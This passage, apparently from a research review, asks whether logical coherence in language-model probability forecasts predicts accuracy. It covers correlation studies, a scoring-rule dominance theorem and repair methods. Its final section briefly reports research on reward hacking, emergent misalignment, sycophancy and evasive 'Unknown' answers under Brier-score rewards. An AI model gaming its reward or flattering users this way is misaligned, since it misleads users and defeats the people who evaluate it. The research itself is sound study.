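| Andrews and Sarkar | A model's average arbitrage profit and its Brier score | 15 models | 0.91, by rank |
| FutureSearch | The average size of a reviewer's changes to an agent's forecasts and the agent's Brier score | Nine agents | 0.85, by rank |
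| Potash | The gap between two of a model's own answers and the error in one of them | 130 gaps for each of seven models | 0.40 to 0.62, by rank |

### Comparing different forecasters

Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because including them would have made a correlation easier to find. These are the correlations for each check when the trader's guaranteed profit is the measure of inconsistency.

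| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 correlation for Cond probably doesn't stand out by chance alone, because Cond and CondCond both had correlations of at least 0.69 on both sets of questions, by both the profit measure and the frequentist one. The correlations for most other checks were less stable. On the platform questions, for example, the correlation for ExpEvidence was 0.20 by one measure and 0.77 by the other for the same forecasts. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on Negation were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

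Always answering 50% passes the Negation check but fails Cond and CondCond. This may be part of the explanation, since a weak forecaster that stays near 50% when unsure would score well on Negation. It can't be the whole explanation, because always answering 50% also passes the And check, which correlated fairly well with accuracy.

Stronger models might simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. To explore this, Paleka and colleagues compared Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models. The correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated somewhat more strongly with Brier scores by the profit measure, at 0.62 and 0.49, and much more strongly by the frequentist measure, at 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency scores therefore seem to contain information that an exam score does not, but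 a stronger test would compare forecasters of equal general ability.

General ability is a less obvious explanation for the correlation of 0.91 that Andrews and Sarkar found, because their most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, ahead of much stronger models such as Claude Fable 5. Memorization could explain some of the correlation, since several of the models had training data from after the test dates. A model that had memorized how a stock moved would give accurate, coherent forecasts. But GPT-OSS-120B came out before those dates, so memorization can't explain its coherence.

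A bigger limitation is that the next day's stock return is very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who used the curve's probabilities every time would expect a Brier score of about 0.205. The 15 models all scored within about 0.01 of this, so the differences in accuracy were small and had little to do with foresight. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy.

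FutureSearch compared its nine agents on 1,430 questions. The reviewer's changes clearly separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while Brier scores separated 22. By both measures, the agent built on Claude Opus 5 came first and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 came last. But some of the agents were different set-ups of the same model, so they were not independent. Even if all nine had been, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.85 would run from about 0.4 to 0.97.

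General ability could explain much of this result. Agents that understand the world better would give the reviewer less to change and would also be more accurate, even if logical consistency contributed nothing to accuracy.

### Comparing answers from the same model

Potash avoided this problem by comparing answers from the same model. In all seven models, the direct answer's error tended to increase with the gap between that answer and the one implied by the model's other probabilities. When the gap was above 0.5 in log-odds, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1, although one model had only two gaps above 0.5 and another had only four.

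Differences in ability between models can't explain this, but differences in difficulty between problems might, since a hard problem can make a model both less coherent and less accurate. Part of the relationship is also mechanical, as Potash points out, because the gap can't be larger than the two answers' errors combined:

|direct − implied| ≤ |direct − truth| + |implied − truth|.

If the two answers are 1 apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.5 or more.

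If the errors in the direct and implied answers are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero, the size of the gap between the answers has a correlation of about 0.46 with the size of the direct answer's error. This is a Pearson correlation, so it is only roughly comparable to the rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62, but it suggests that two noisy answers to the same question could produce most of the relationship.

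The gap is still useful as a warning because a user can calculate it without knowing the truth, but a user can't tell from it which answer to trust. It would not be useful as a warning if both answers were usually wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The implied answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When the gap was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

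### A correction that always improves the total score

A theorem links coherence to accuracy more directly. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. No set of forecasts beats a coherent set in this way.

The theorem applies to proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is one such rule. If someone believes an event has a 60% chance, stating 0.6 gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.24, while stating 0.65 gives 0.2425.

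In one of Predd and colleagues' examples, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 to event E and 0.55 to event F, although F must happen if E does. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 for both events. The table shows the total squared error for each pair of forecasts.

| Outcome | Forecasts of 0.95 and 0.55 | Forecasts of 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| E and F both happen | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Only F happens | 1.105 | 0.625 |
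| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The proof for the Brier score uses the solid of coherent forecasts, whose corners are the atoms. Let q be the incoherent forecasts, p the nearest point in the solid, and v the atom that occurs. The total squared error of q is the squared distance from q to v. The angle at p between the lines to q and v must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step from p towards v would lead to a coherent point closer to q. For a triangle with such an angle, Pythagoras' theorem becomes an inequality:

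(distance from q to v)² ≥ (distance from p to v)² + (distance from q to p)².

The correction therefore reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance from q to p. In the example, the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which is the improvement in the top and bottom rows of the table.

The same argument works for other proper scoring rules if we replace squared distance with each rule's own measure of how far apart two sets of forecasts are, which is how Hess and Levine describe the theorem. For the logarithmic score, the guaranteed improvement equals the trader's profit that Paleka and colleagues calculate. Their version of the theorem assumes that the rule is continuous and adds up the scores for separate events. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, reports that the theorem also holds for continuous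 rules that don't add up separate scores, and shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

The theorem compares incoherent forecasts with a corrected version of the same forecasts, not with another forecaster's. It guarantees only that the total squared error falls, so the error on an individual forecast can rise. If E and F both happen, the squared error for E rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625, but the total falls because the error for F drops by more.

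The guaranteed gain is also small when the incoherence is small, because it depends on the square of the correction. If every forecast moves by two percentage points, the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score is only 0.0004. For the three bills, where each of the six forecasts moves by 1/30, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.0011.

Part of the correlation in the stock experiment also follows from the theorem, because Andrews and Sarkar measured coherence and accuracy on the same 14 forecasts. Making the least coherent model's forecasts coherent would improve its Brier score by at least 0.1994² / 14 = 0.0028, however the stocks performed, where 0.1994 is the model's average arbitrage profit. The scores of all 15 models covered a range of only 0.019. The improvement would be several times larger if many of the 14 forecasts needed changes of about 0.2.

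### Why local repairs didn't help

Paleka and colleagues tried to use this kind of correction to build a better forecaster, called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it writes one or more related questions, gets forecasts for all the questions from an ordinary language model, corrects them together using the prices the trader would choose, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question. They tested it with GPT-4o-mini, using Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence, and in some versions applied the procedure to its own output up to four times.

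The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the corrections. The improvement was largest for Negation and smallest for ExpEvidence, and correcting for Negation and Paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a better total score for a whole group of forecasts. ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one forecast from each group, and that one may get worse. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, and the correction changes them to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.61 to 0.605, but the squared error for the event alone rises from 0.25 to about 0.30.

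Correcting each question in a separate group can also leave the results inconsistent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. To answer the original question, ArbitrageForecaster compares 0.5 with 0.6 and returns about 0.55. To answer the first paraphrase, it compares 0.6 with 0.7 and returns about 0.65. The two answers should be equal, but they are still 0.1 apart.

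Correcting all three forecasts together would change each to 0.6 and reduce their total squared error by 0.02, whether or not the event happened. Negation is easier to repair because negating a question twice gives the original question, so starting from either question can lead to the same group and the same correction.

### Repairs that use outside knowledge

FutureSearch had more success with repairs based on a reviewer's judgment. The reviewing model's changes improved the average Brier score of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031. The improvement was statistically significant for four of them:

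| Agent | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 |
| GPT-5.5, in a different set-up | 0.0017 |

These gains are small, but 0.003 is about the difference between the agents in second and fourth place. The average improvement was 0.0048 among the forecasts that the reviewer changed. Agents that needed larger changes tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

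The theorem can't explain these gains, because most of the repaired forecasts were already logically possible. The reviewer improved them by using information about the world, so the gains may have come mainly from adding a second forecaster rather than from making the forecasts more consistent. To separate the two effects, FutureSearch could have the same model review each forecast separately and compare the gains.

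Coherence can also help calibrate a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes a method in which a model invents alternative answers and rates its confidence in each one separately. If the model is very confident in several answers that can't all be correct, the method lowers its confidence in the original answer. This gave better calibration than asking the model to rate all the answers together. The paper also reports that models were more often correct when their separate ratings were more coherent.

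### When coherence becomes the training target

Even if more coherent models tend to be more accurate, training a model to be coherent might not improve its accuracy. A model can satisfy many consistency conditions without learning anything about the world, for example by always answering 50%. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their consistency scores might learn to do well on the checks without making better forecasts.

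Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, had a related problem. They wanted to find out what a language model internally represents as true without telling it any correct answers. They turned each yes/no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and trained a probe on the model's internal activity to give each statement a probability. The probe's penalty for each question was

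[P(yes) + P(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of P(yes) and P(no)]².

The left-hand part is the Negation check. The right-hand part stops the probe from passing by always answering 50%.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy this condition perfectly. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 when a question has an even number of words and 0 when it has an odd number, and give "no" the remaining probability. Its penalty would be zero, although its answers would have nothing to do with the truth. In experiments, adding an irrelevant word to some prompts could lead the probe to detect that word instead of the correct answer.

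More logical checks would catch the probe that counts words, because its answers to related questions would soon conflict. But false answers that are consistent with each other would pass even a test of the whole set.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the case for training on consistency anyway. They point out that developers usually score each answer separately, which can't reveal some common faults. A model that changes its answer to please the user, for instance, may give a reasonable answer each time, and the problem appears only when someone compares the answers. They propose scoring groups of related answers, with the training objective

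(ordinary training score) + λ × (consistency score),

where λ sets how much consistency matters. They argue that it is often easier to judge whether two answers conflict than to specify what a consistent model should say, so existing models could do much of the judging.

Pres and colleagues agree that a model might learn to avoid contradictions by giving cautious, unhelpful answers. They therefore want developers to combine consistency with other training goals or limit how far consistency training can change the model. They leave open whether such training would make models worse at tasks that need flexibility. Their paper makes an argument and reports no new experiments in its main text.

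Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their linear program to calculate the consistency score for probabilities, as Andrews also proposes. Developers would then not need a second model to judge the forecasts.

Experiments so far show that training can improve consistency, but give little evidence that greater consistency improves accuracy. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times while seeing its earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence, so its probabilities should not change on average. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers, then settled. Training models with a penalty for drift made them substantially more consistent and improved their calibration, without reducing accuracy.

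Training a model to be accurate doesn't automatically make it coherent, or vice versa. Matta and colleagues found that common methods for improving calibration left violations of coherence unchanged. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on real outcomes, its average consistency improved, but it did worse on the Negation check.

Rewarding accurate probabilities can also encourage evasive answers. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model on open-ended questions using only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. A developer who adds a coherence penalty would have to watch for similar behaviour, because Dragonevskiy's training removed most of a model's measured incoherence but made it almost certain about most questions.

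Consistency training can also make an existing fault worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven training methods on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in other ways too. But all seven more often increased than reduced sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

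Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes intermittent faults but can strengthen those that appear reliably. Much of the reduction in intermittent faults came from training the models on their own answers, even without selecting the most consistent ones. For methods that do select answers, they proved that the result depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are better or worse than the rest.

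Their models were not forecasters, but the same reasoning suggests that consistency training could reduce random differences between a model's forecasts while leaving a shared bias in place. If a model overestimates the risk of war however someone words the question, training it to give consistent answers does not push the estimate down. To find out whether coherence training improves accuracy, a developer could train two copies of a forecaster on the same outcomes, add a coherence penalty for only one, and compare their Brier scores on new questions.
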